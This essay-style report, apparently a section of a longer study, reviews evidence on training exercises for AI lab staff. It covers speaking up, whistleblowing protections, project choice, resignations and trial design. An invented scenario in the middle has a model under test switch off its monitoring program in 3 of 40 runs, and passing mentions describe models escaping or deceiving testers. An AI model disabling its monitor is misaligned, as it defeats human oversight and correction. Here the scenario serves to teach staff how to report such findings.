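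This is a good reason to run an exercise with people who work together. Strangers might have an excellent discussion and then return to separate teams where nothing has changed. It is also a reason to include the manager, although some people will say less when the manager is present.

Managers can easily undo the effect. Jones and colleagues describe a project that introduced meetings at 25 sites, meant to let staff speak up safely. At each of the seven sites where it failed, a leader insisted on controlling the agenda or suppressed criticism, and staff stopped trying. An exercise in which managers practise hearing unwelcome news two days before a launch might achieve more than another workshop for the people who have to deliver such news.

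A friendly tone from a senior colleague may not be enough to get people to speak up. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) had an actor playing a senior anaesthetist make wrong decisions in either a bossy or an inclusive style. The style made no significant difference to how likely trainees were to speak up. But the trainees met this person only in a simulation, and psychological safety depends partly on what people remember happening to the last colleague who objected.

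The debrief can also do harm. In a simulation study by Dufresne, summarised by O'Donovan and McAuliffe, teams had lower psychological safety when the debrief leader judged their performance negatively. If a facilitator tells an engineer "you should have escalated sooner", the engineer may be less likely to admit to hesitating next time, even if the criticism is right.

### What holds AI staff back

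Raising a concern outside the team or company is much riskier. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, chosen at random from public lists of notable cases. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped the careers of 17% to 30%. These are ranges because the facts of some cases are unclear.

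Only four people (13%) are known to have sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. This is weak evidence of what most whistleblowers want, because a case is more likely to become famous if the public knows who was behind it. Beri and Baker could also include only people who got their message out, and those who gave up may have been more afraid or had worse luck.

At least 87% of these people had some moral motive. An exercise that convinced staff a danger was serious might strengthen that motive. But many of them also had to overcome fear of retaliation, social pressure, or doubt that anyone would act on their report, each present in at least 40% of cases.

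The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has found similar worries. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which calls on the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews and an anonymous survey. Many insiders didn't know or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would be useless, or even a trap. One thought "subtle, indirect consequences" more likely than outright dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training.

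AIWI gives no figures for these findings, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may trust their employers less than most of their colleagues do. AIWI has also set up a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Respondents needn't name their employer, and the survey includes questions about the industry that outsiders should find hard to answer. The survey still depends on volunteers, but even rough percentages would be more useful than a handful of quotations.

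Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from contacting regulators, and that it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Even if an agreement can't legally prevent such contact, an engineer without a lawyer may not know that.

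Money can also deter staff from speaking up. According to Transformer, most OpenAI staff work under contracts that let the company dismiss them at any time, and they could lose large future payouts if it did. Suppose an engineer expects to receive $2 million in stock over the next two years and thinks that making a report carries a 10% chance of being fired. The expected loss is $200,000, before counting the harm to their career. An exercise might help the engineer estimate the chance of being fired more accurately, but it can't change how much stock they would lose.

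### What the law and company policies protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI staff from retaliation for whistleblowing. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

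SB 53's specific protection might not cover an engineer who trains models and happens to see a worrying log, because that engineer might not be responsible for managing such risks. It also doesn't cover telling a journalist. Transformer notes that an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set lower thresholds for what they could disclose.

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report suspected breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of its own rules. In November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting them. These measures are most useful when somebody can point to a rule that the company has broken. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that conventional protections may not easily cover warnings about existential risk.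 A company could follow every rule and its own safety framework and still be about to train a system that its staff think nobody can control.

Other laws may help, such as US rules on financial whistleblowing, which could protect an employee whose concerns include investors being misled. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but Transformer called new federal protection unlikely in the short term. Beri and Baker recommend going further by creating a government office that takes anonymous reports, advises people before they report, and pays them a share of any fine.

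Company whistleblowing policies are hard to compare because few are public. Among six companies, AIWI lists only OpenAI's policy as public, though the list may predate Anthropic's plan to publish its own, which Transformer reported in late 2025. OpenAI's policy gives little detail about specific protections, according to Transformer, and its reporting channels go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

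None of the six publishes figures on how many concerns staff raise, what happens to those concerns, or how many of the people who raised them later left. By contrast, in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing. The EU's Code of Practice encourages companies to check whether staff feel able to raise concerns, but staff would probably learn more from seeing what happened to earlier reports.

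### One decision, worked through

In this invented exercise, an engineer who tests models gets a folder of ordinary paperwork. A model is due for release in two days. In 3 of 40 test runs, it switched off the program monitoring it. The draft safety report lists no such cases in 37 valid runs. The engineer's manager has written that the other three runs had a faulty setup and that there is no time to repeat them.

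If the engineer notices the problem, they first have to work out what they know. They have the logs, the draft report and the manager's message, but they don't know whether the setup was faulty and have no evidence that anyone is lying.

The engineer can raise a concern without settling either question. Even if the manager is right about the three runs, 37 clean ones are weak reassurance. A model that switches off its monitor in 5% of runs would still have about a 15% chance of producing 37 clean runs (0.95³⁷ ≈ 0.15). The engineer can therefore ask for more runs and a sentence in the report about the three excluded ones, without accusing anyone.

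This part of the exercise deals with uncertainty about the issue, which was among the most frequent answers when Raemer and colleagues asked anaesthetists what made it hard to speak up. Research described in the magazine The Psychologist suggests that organisations should teach people what counts as enough evidence to speak out, instead of concentrating on protecting them afterwards.

The engineer then raises the concern with the manager, played by a colleague, who politely refuses. The engineer tries again with a more specific request for 20 more runs by Thursday night, supervised by someone from another team. The manager refuses again, and the engineer has to choose where to take the concern next.

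| Channel | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The executive who approves releases | Can delay the launch before Friday | Faces the same deadline as the manager |
| The anonymous internal channel | Hides the engineer's name | Few people have seen the logs, so the manager may guess who reported it |
| A government authority | Doesn't answer to the company | May not act by Friday, and legal protection may depend on the engineer's job |
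| A journalist | Can create public pressure | Offers the least legal protection and could breach a confidentiality agreement |

With two days left, the executive is probably the best choice, since nobody else on the list is likely to act in time. The engineer writes three sentences saying what happened in the runs, what the draft report leaves out, and what they want done before release. They note where the logs are stored but don't copy them to a personal account, because that could give the company a separate reason to dismiss the engineer.

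The facilitator now hands over a second card. Two weeks have passed, the model is public, and nobody has replied. The engineer must decide whether to go outside the company. Real whistleblowers often reach this point. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports went outside the organisation, but at least 83% of the last ones did. A lawyer independent of the company could join the session here to explain which of the engineer's options the law would protect.

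Players should then swap roles, so that the engineer finds out how the concern sounds to a manager with a launch on Friday. In some versions, the three runs should turn out to have been faulty, so that the person who objected was wrong. Otherwise players learn that the objector is always right, which won't prepare them for the embarrassment of being wrong in front of colleagues.

### What practice can't fix

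An engineer who has done this once should find it easier to judge the evidence, word the request and remember whom to contact. They may also learn that their colleagues would have backed them. The anaesthetists in Raemer and colleagues' study often said they could speak up because they had a second opinion or help from someone else. If everyone on a team takes part, attending doesn't mark anyone out as a potential whistleblower.

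But if the employer runs the session, managers may learn which engineers would go to a regulator. Players who realise this will choose the executive, and the company may conclude that its staff trust the internal channels. An outside facilitator who keeps no record of individual choices would reduce this problem, though colleagues in the room would still remember them.

The exercise doesn't change the engineer's contract, stock or legal position. It might even discourage some people from reporting, because engineers who aren't covered by SB 53 would learn that in an honest session. They would be better informed, and perhaps more sensibly cautious, but a company that judged the exercise by the number of reports would see no benefit.

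A script also can't overcome staff's doubt that anyone will act on their concerns. A facilitator could write an ending in which the executive delays the launch and thanks the engineer, but staff who remember a real concern that led to no action would have little reason to believe it. The company could instead use the session to present the last ten serious concerns staff raised, with names removed, and show what it did about each.

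## Do exercises change what people choose to work on and build?

Exercises sometimes lead people to build the same product more carefully, for example by checking their training data or adding a monitor. There is much less evidence that they lead people to choose a different project. Nobody seems to have followed staff at a frontier lab after an exercise to see who moved to a safety team, turned down an assignment or resigned. The closest studies were of data scientists and engineers at ordinary companies, and mostly concerned everyday harms such as bias.

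### Data scientists who saw no problem

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) began *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* with fieldwork at a technology organisation that wanted its staff to take up responsible AI (RAI), the work of finding and reducing the harms an AI system could cause. In 2023 the researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions and interviewed five people.

The organisation's keen governance team wrote templates and trained and coached people, but the data scientists mostly ignored this work. Responsible AI came up only once in the project meetings, in passing. One team filled in its templates after the fact to satisfy clients. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

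Nahar and colleagues suspected that people had heard so much about race and gender bias that they thought responsible AI covered little else. So they built a system that uses a language model to write short stories about harms the reader's own project could cause. They wanted these stories to be concrete, severe, surprising, relevant and varied. In one, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessibility elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the one employee who depends on it is trapped inside for hours.

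They then tested the stories on 29 practitioners. Each used two sections of a Microsoft form to assess the possible harms of a project of their own. Everyone did the first section without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each person either vivid stories or ordinary ones of similar length. The language model wrote the ordinary stories from a single simple prompt. The table gives the averages.

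| Group | Minutes, first section | Minutes, second section | Harms listed, first section | Harms listed, second section | New categories of harm, second section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Vivid stories | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.31 | 2.31 | 1.38 |

People who read vivid stories spent twice as long on the second section as people who read ordinary ones. The difference stayed large after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had spent on the first section. But time is a crude measure, because confused people also take longer and readers could ask for extra stories. One reader spent 31 minutes on five extra stories.

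The new categories of harm are more informative, because they suggest that readers considered kinds of harm they had previously ignored. Readers may have taken some of those categories directly from the stories, though, since the vivid stories covered a slightly wider range. On average, readers of the vivid stories listed only one more harm than before.

The stories seemed to help most with participants who hadn't cared about responsible AI. One, who "didn't really believe in" it, spent two minutes on the first section and listed no harms. After reading vivid stories, the same person conceded that a code-writing model could work badly for code that isn't in English. The five participants who were already committed to responsible AI listed much the same harms whichever stories they read. A lab's safety researchers probably resemble those five. An engineer who is worried about AI in general,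 but thinks that a particular model is some other team's responsibility, may be more like the other participants.

Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, having experts review data, and running safety checks before training on it. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one had changed nothing, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, and one had plans for later but had already shared lessons with a responsible AI team.

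This is encouraging but weak evidence. People who had done something had more reason to reply, and nobody checked their answers. No respondent reported dropping a project. Most of the changes were ones a data scientist can make without asking many people. During the study, one participant called filtering training data "pretty painless to deploy", but holding back a frontier model would be much harder.

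The participants also read about everyday harms and didn't act anything out, so the experiment is stronger evidence for scenarios about people's own work than for role-play.

### Drills about a team's own products

*Data Ethics Emergency Drill* (Hanschke, Rees and colleagues, 2024) combined the two. In the drill, members of a data science team play themselves in an online meeting while receiving bad news about something they have built. In the sample scenario, customer relations emails that immigrants have been complaining since the company began using speech recognition on calls. A manager then writes that the training data contains no non-native speakers. Finally, the chief executive wants a public reply to a well-known researcher who has criticised the company on Twitter.

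At least one team member helps write the scenario and attends as a "mole", who fills in missing details and keeps the discussion going. Writing the scenario takes at least half a day, and running the drill and reflecting on it take another half day.

Hanschke and colleagues ran three drills with 16 people from two British companies. A colleague who hadn't been involved then interviewed seven participants 9 to 15 months later, a much longer gap than in most studies of exercises. Soon after its drill, one team faced a real customer request that clashed with its values, a problem the drill had touched on. A participant said the drill had helped the team treat the decision as the organisation's, "instead of feeling like it was on one person's shoulders". Three others had added monitoring to projects that resembled their drills. Another thought the drill had helped the team finish some projects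 already under way.

This is probably the best evidence that a role-play can affect what an industry team builds. However, the teams had volunteered, their managers supported the drills, and there was no comparison group. One participant found it hard to separate the drill's lessons from other improvements the team was making. Hanschke and colleagues also warn that a drill could go very differently in a strict hierarchy or a toxic workplace. According to the thesis *This is a drill*, Hanschke eventually tested the method with three industry teams, but three is still very few.

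A frontier lab could easily copy the format. The first email might report that a model in testing had behaved oddly, the second that an older model already being sold did the same, and the third that a customer had noticed. Participants would have to decide how to respond using their own tools and authority, and would quickly find out if nobody knew how to withdraw the older model.

In Judgment Call, a game designed around Microsoft's ethical principles, players imagine other people's experience of a product. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes its four stages. Players list everyone the product might affect, including people it excludes. Each player then writes reviews of the product as one of those people, with an assigned ethical value and stance. The group picks out the most pressing problems and proposes solutions. Because players write as people who have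 encountered the product, the game seems better suited to improving a product than to deciding whether to build it.

Seo and colleagues adapted the game so that language models could run it and take part. In each of 15 groups, three students and three AI participants discussed a contact lens that records memories, and a fourth AI facilitated. One AI participant represented care ethics, one duties and principles, and one practicality. The students' self-rated awareness of ethical issues rose by 1.43 standard deviations, and their self-rated ability to reason about consequences rose by 1.28.

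Those effects are very large for an hour's discussion, and much of them may not be real. All 45 participants were science and engineering undergraduates, there was no comparison group, and the students seem likely to have given answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also didn't measure whether the students would design anything differently.

The AI participants' behaviour may be more useful to a lab. They kept raising unpopular points regardless of what colleagues might think, and one student began to wonder whether the care ethics character would accept a given solution. Junior engineers might find it easier to support an objection that an AI participant had already made. But students also complained that the AI participants agreed with nearly everything, which would be a serious fault in a character meant to argue against a launch.

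### The case against games

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) doubt that hypothetical games lead directly to changes in real products. They watched 16 people in four teams play *What Could Go Wrong?* Three of the teams worked at two large companies, and the fourth was a group of activists. Players combine a card naming a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with one naming a user or event, such as a blind user, random crashes or locusts. They then discuss the harms that might follow.

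The game broadened the conversation. In interviews afterwards, players said they had spoken more freely because nothing was at stake. Widder and colleagues argue that this is also the game's weakness. If people speak freely because no real project is at stake, the conversation is unlikely to change one. A participant who had attended earlier training based on hypothetical cases said people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects.

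This is a serious objection to a lab exercise in which engineers play foreign ministers. The engineers may speak frankly about what China should do, then return to work on a product launch that nobody discussed during the exercise. But Widder and colleagues mostly report what players thought of a single 90-minute session, and they did not check months later whether any product had changed.

Hanschke and colleagues' interviews suggest the opposite, although they did not write them as a reply. The exercises may explain the difference, since one used random cards and the other used problems that a team could expect to face at work. To make participants less defensive, Hanschke and colleagues also told them that the drill wouldn't affect performance reviews and kept their names from the wider team. Nahar and colleagues cite Widder's objection when explaining why games may hold people's attention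 only briefly, and their own stories were about participants' current projects.

Neither set of results refutes the objection for decisions that cost a company a lot of money. Adding a monitor to an insurance model takes a few days and a sympathetic manager, whereas delaying a frontier model might require the chief executive's approval and lose the company its lead.

Widder and colleagues think games can help people find allies. During one session, the "random crashes" card prompted a man to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. They had often discussed safety, but he had never mentioned it. A player at another company said the game had helped show "who my allies are in this fight". An engineer is in a much stronger position to refuse an assignment if colleagues would refuse it too.

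### What safety training adds

Researchers have studied training for physically dangerous jobs much more thoroughly. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* summarises a 2006 review in which Burke and colleagues sorted training methods by how much they engaged people. Lectures, videos and pamphlets ranked lowest, feedback and interactive computer courses ranked in the middle, and hands-on practice ranked highest.

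More engaging training taught people more and did more to reduce accidents, illnesses and injuries. Results for how safely people worked were mixed but tended to favor more engaging training too. Burke and colleagues judged the most engaging methods about three times as effective as the least engaging.

In 2011, Burke and colleagues published a second meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) on whether the severity of a hazard affects how well training works. When the hazard was severe, engaging training improved knowledge and safe working considerably more than less engaging training did, but when the hazard was mild, the two worked about equally well. If this carries over to AI, labs should prefer exercises to slides for teaching staff about catastrophic risk.

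But what works in safety training for builders may not carry over very well to AI labs. Builders practise with the same harness they use at work, and everyone agrees on how to wear it. Nobody knows the correct way to handle a superhuman AI system, so a facilitator can't demonstrate it. A closer match would be practice at a specific task, such as stopping a training run or reading the logs of a model that might be hiding something. Even then, learning to work safely is different from deciding what to build.

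Changing attitudes seems harder than teaching skills. *Virtual learning environment and its relationship with worker characteristics* cites research by Loosemore and Malouf in which mandatory training improved construction workers' average safety attitude score by only 3.78%. The paper suggests role-plays and games as possible improvements to such training. A compulsory annual safety course at a lab would probably have little effect either, unless staff practise something they will have to do.

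Choosing a project is more like choosing an investment. In a 2015 paper on scenario planning, Phadnis and colleagues found that experts changed their opinion of a long-term investment depending on how well it did in the scenario they were considering. A research manager might react the same way. After a scenario in which a thief steals the model, the manager might think security was the best use of ten engineers. After one in which the model deceives its testers, the manager might choose interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) instead. The manager would do better to work through several scenarios and look for projects that help in most of them.

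### Who decides what an engineer works on

Suppose an engineer leaves an exercise convinced that the lab needs better monitoring. Their manager has assigned them to make the next model faster, and the launch is in six weeks. The engineer can suggest a monitoring project, but someone else has to approve it, find the computing power and take over their unfinished work on speed.

Members of the company teams that Widder and colleagues studied described several of these limits. One said her managers encouraged her to prioritize work with more impact on a product. Others expected colleagues to dismiss a concern as an unlikely "edge case" or to doubt that discussing it was worth the time. Teams felt able to influence how a product worked but had much less say over whether the company should build it. Some people saw ethics as the job of a specialist committee, while others thought this division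 was a large part of the problem.

Concern about reputation can also affect which problems people raise and what they work on. One woman, whose colleagues had told her she was too negative, was trying to save her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. Widder and colleagues also cite research in which workers feared that raising fairness problems could hurt their chances of promotion. At a lab that promotes people for the models they ship, an engineer who spends six months on a monitor that never catches anything may have little evidence to support a promotion, even if the monitor was a good idea.

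Tech Policy Press' *Leveling Up to Responsible AI Through Simulations* describes an April 2024 exercise in which scholars, reporters and programmers tried to ship an AI product responsibly under Agile, a way of building software in short cycles. It argues that Agile teams move so fast that developers share information only with those who need it, which leaves nobody able to judge the system as a whole. An engineer who sees only one part of a model may not know that their project is dangerous.

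Competition also puts pressure on managers. A manager who moves five people to safety work may miss a deadline that a rival meets. In *Intelligence Rising*, no team delayed its most powerful system over imminent safety concerns.

These limits make transfers to safety teams a poor measure of whether an exercise worked. If eight participants want to move and the safety team has two vacancies, at most two will move, and an organiser who counted transfers would miss the other six. If the company happened to open ten safety jobs in the same week, the organiser might credit the exercise with moves that the vacancies had caused. A better measure would be the number of applications, compared with the number from similar staff who hadn't taken part.

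Companies can remove some of these obstacles with little effort. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (2026), Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues gave 30 designers a website about values and harms. The designers liked its content but found it hard to use because it was separate from their everyday tools, so the researchers rebuilt it inside a program that designers already used. A lab could put the questions from an exercise into the form that engineers fill in before a training run. It could also give each participant a few days to work on whatever problem the exercise exposed, which would show whether they wanted to do the work once they had the time.

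Group exercises might also let quieter staff influence priorities. *Responsible & Inclusive Cards* (Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues, 2023) reports that taking turns with a set of cards reduced gaps in power between participants and helped them identify concrete ways to improve their work. But participants don't stay equal for long after an exercise if one of them sets the others' goals. An exercise would probably affect a lab's projects more if the people who assign those projects took part.

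### Should worried staff leave?

Some people may decide after an exercise that they shouldn't work at a frontier lab. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for leaving in an October 2026 essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

One argument for leaving is that a capable engineer speeds up the race whatever they believe. Their presence may also reassure outsiders that the company is run responsibly. Staying can become a habit that is easy to justify, especially for someone who owns a lot of stock and expects to be useful in a future emergency. People who leave can work on safety or regulation elsewhere, and they can speak more freely unless they have signed an agreement that limits what they say. A resignation may also draw public attention to the danger, as Jacob Coxon's did.

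The first argument for staying is that a lab can replace people who leave. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who contribute equally, and it takes three months to replace one who leaves with someone just as good. The lab loses a thousandth of three months' work, which delays it by about two hours. The replacement may also care less about safety, so resignations could leave fewer people to object to a reckless launch.

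Staff may also have access to unreleased models, test results and the full versions of risk reports, which outsiders can't see, and a safety researcher may need that access to do useful work. If something goes badly wrong, a current employee, unlike someone who left a year earlier, may be able to stop it or at least tell a regulator what the logs contain.

Both arguments depend on the job. Someone who tests models and can delay a release has a much better reason to stay than someone whose only task is to make training faster. The replacement argument is also weaker for people with rare skills and for large groups. If 100 of the 1,000 researchers left together and the lab needed a year to replace them, it would lose about five weeks. That might be enough to make executives negotiate before anyone resigned.

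The effect of leaving a lab also depends on where people go next. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and created one of its strongest competitors, so leaving one lab doesn't necessarily slow the race. But people who stay to change a company may not be able to stay long. Widder and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru, who both departed from Google, Whittaker after organising against military drone technology and Gebru after raising concerns about ever-larger language models.

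A resignation after an exercise would be much stronger evidence of changed priorities than a survey answer, but it wouldn't show whether the exercise had made the world safer. Resignations also give employers a reason to avoid the most honest scenarios. A company that loses several senior researchers after an exercise is unlikely to book another, even if their decisions to leave were sensible.

An exercise could still help people choose more carefully between staying and leaving. Before it ends, players could privately list what would make them refuse a project or resign, then reread the list a year later. Their employer should never see these lists. Many players would probably not do what they had written, but someone who wrote "I'll leave if we release a model that we can't contain" would at least notice if they were still there after such a release.

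## How could a lab test whether an exercise works?

A lab with a few thousand employees could get a useful answer within a year by randomly assigning about 115 teams to an exercise, a briefing or a waiting list, and comparing them six months later. The trial could detect a moderate change in attitudes, but probably couldn't show whether an exercise leads to more whistleblowing.

No AI lab seems to have published a trial like this, but the drug maker Sandoz/Novartis has taken part in a larger one. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) randomly assigned about 1,000 teams, with more than 7,000 employees in total, to three groups. Managers in two groups received a one-page guide and emails urging them to meet each team member regularly. One group's guide was about employees' personal needs, and the other's was about removing obstacles to their work.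 Managers in the third group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

After six weeks, psychological safety within teams had risen by 1.8 points more on a 100-point scale in the "needs" group than in the third group, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. But staff felt no freer to speak their minds in the company as a whole. An email is a much weaker intervention than an afternoon of role-play, and most of the staff were not AI engineers. Still, the trial shows that a large employer can randomise whole teams without disrupting their work.

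### Three groups of teams

In an AI lab's version, the first group would work through a catastrophe scenario and then hold a debrief. The second would spend just as long in a briefing, where an expert presents the same facts and answers questions. The third would do the exercise only after the final survey.

The main comparison is between the exercise and the briefing. If both groups become equally worried, the facts probably caused the change and acting them out added little. The briefing also puts people under similar pressure to look concerned, so demand effects distort the comparison less. The waiting-list group shows how much people's views change without either one, for example if another lab's model escapes in month three and all three groups read about it.

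Researchers from outside the company would survey everyone shortly before the session, on the same day, and six months later.

The trial randomises teams because team members take part together and because participants would tell colleagues who sit nearby about the exercise. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, warn that this design needs more people and can introduce new biases. They advise randomising the smallest workable units, so a lab should assign teams rather than whole departments. Some people would still discuss the exercise with other teams, which would make it look less effective than it was.

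They also advise recruiting participants before assigning the groups. If managers knew that their team would get the role-play, keen managers might encourage people to join and sceptical ones might say their staff were too busy. The researchers should therefore randomly assign the groups only after every participant has agreed to take part and answered the first survey.

The researchers should first sort teams by type of work and by how much their members know about AI risk, then randomly assign teams to groups within each category. Otherwise chance could put most of the safety researchers in one group. They also need several facilitators, because if one gifted person ran every session, the trial would mostly test that person's skill.

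### What to measure

| Link in the chain | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk perception | Probability estimates for several harms, with a sentence of reasons for each | A changed number may express the same uncertainty |
| Safety attitude | Choices between launch plans with different delays, costs and amounts of testing | Nobody pays for the delay |
| Intention to speak up | Whether people can name the right channel for an example case and say they would use it, and later whether they have used one | Knowing the channel doesn't remove fear |
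| Action | Hours spent on safety work and proposals for more of it | Managers control much of people's time |

The reasons participants give make their probability estimates much easier to interpret. Someone who goes from 5% to 10% because "nobody on the night shift can stop a run" has learned something colleagues can check, while a participant who writes "it felt so real" may only have a vivid memory.

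Proposals for safety work could be the best measure of whether the exercise leads people to act. Six months after the sessions, the company would invite everyone in the trial to submit one paragraph on a safety problem they want to work on, and promise two weeks of working time for the ten best. This would give people a reason to apply even if the safety team had no vacancies. The judges wouldn't know who had done the exercise.

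The researchers should also ask people, at the first survey and again on the day of the session, how likely each of twenty events is to happen within six months. They can score the forecasts for accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. If six of the twenty events happen, someone who gave every event 30% scores 0.21 and someone who gave every event 10% scores 0.25. If only one happens, the scores are 0.11 and 0.05.

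If AI safety had a bad half-year, the group the sessions had frightened most would have an advantage. The best way to guard against this is to choose varied events and check whether people can tell the likely ones from the unlikely ones. If six events happened, someone who had given those six 60% and the rest 10% would score 0.055, far better than either person who gave every event the same probability.

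Using several measures raises the chance that at least one result will look significant by luck. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁴). The researchers should name one main measure in advance, perhaps the launch choices at six months, and treat the others as supporting evidence.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the exercise and the briefing. With n people in each group, the standard error of that difference (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) is √(2/n) standard deviations. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a result as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting there, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger.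 Setting 0.3 equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175 people per group.

That sample would be enough if everyone's answers were independent, but teammates share a manager, a session and probably some opinions. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) explains how to correct for this. With teams of eight and a within-team correlation of 0.1, meaning that 10% of the variation in answers lies between teams, the researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. They then need about 298 people, or 38 teams, per group, which makes 114 teams and 912 people across three groups. If each session lasts four hours, that takes about 3,650 hours, or two years of one engineer's working time.

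The correlation is a guess. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching in hospitals and similar settings, and the planners of a workplace trial in *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care* used 0.037. At that value, the lab would need only about 220 people per group. But a heated session could shift a whole team's views the same way and raise the correlation above 0.1, so the higher figure seems a sensible precaution.

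Adding teams helps much more than enlarging them. If the correlation between teammates' responses is 0.1, a team of eight provides as much information as 4.7 independent people, and a team of sixteen provides only as much as 6.4.

The first survey also reduces the number of participants needed. If first and last answers correlate at 0.6, both for individuals and for team averages, the required sample falls by 36%, to about 190 per group, according to a formula from Rutterford and colleagues. Recruiting 300 per group would then leave room for people who skip the last survey. The researchers would still have to find out why people had left. An engineer who resigned over safety after the exercise would be missing from the final answers, even though the resignation might be the exercise's largest effect on anyone.

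A difference of 0.3 may be optimistic for experienced staff, who seem to change their views less than newcomers do. If the expected difference is 0.15, the trial needs four times as many people, about 1,185 per group, or about 760 if it uses data from the first survey. Only the largest labs could manage that alone. A small lab could in theory get a statistically significant result from as few as eight teams, but Hemming and Taljaard explain that results are much more credible with more teams, so small labs would do better to run one trial together.

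### Why whistleblowing is so hard to count

Suppose 2% of staff would normally file a formal report during the trial and the exercise doubles this to 4%. Detecting that change would require about 1,140 people per group before correcting for teams and about 1,930 after, so comparing just two groups would require nearly 3,900 people.

Even 2% is probably too high for six months. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 4,052 organisations, which received a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate, a group of 300 would produce two or three reports in half a year. About half of all reports concern workplace conduct such as harassment, so perhaps one would be about something else, possibly expenses.

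NAVEX sells reporting software, and its data leave out organisations with fewer than ten reports a year. Rates also vary widely, from at most 0.3 reports per 100 employees in the lowest tenth of organisations to at least 13.6 in the highest tenth. A lab should therefore start from its own figures and check which sources they include. Organisations that logged concerns from every source, including emails and conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that logged only web forms and hotlines.

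A bigger company would still face the other problems. An anonymous report doesn't show which group its sender was in, and a channel that recorded this would be less anonymous. The company may never learn that someone has contacted a regulator. Reports could also rise in one group because its teams worked on a more dangerous model. Researchers also can't ethically create a real danger to see who reports it.

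Castro and colleagues found a partial solution when they surveyed staff about meetings. The company didn't let them identify people or teams, so they recorded only which of the three groups each person belonged to. Outside researchers could ask lab staff in the same way whether they had raised a safety concern in the past six months. This survey would include concerns raised informally with a manager, which are surely more common than formal reports. But the researchers couldn't link the answers to earlier ones or account for which team each person was on.

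### Testing the debrief

The trial could also test whether the debrief matters, since organisers rely on it heavily. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The typical debrief took about 18 minutes. But many of the studies didn't assign people at random, and Tannenbaum and Cerasoli deliberately left out attitudes, so the performance gains are poor evidence that a debrief would make engineers accept a longer delay before a launch.

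Keiser and Arthur did include attitudes in a later meta-analysis, but these covered things like satisfaction and confidence, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies. An engineer could leave an exercise satisfied and confident without giving safety any more weight.

The two analyses also differ on who should lead a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found debriefs with a facilitator about three times as effective as those without, but hardly any of their studies lacked a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that team debriefs about team performance worked better when teams led themselves. The choice matters in AI exercises because a facilitator's views can shape what players conclude. A lab could compare the two approaches by giving half of the exercise teams a facilitator and the other half a sheet of questions. With 19 teams in each half, however,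 the trial would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

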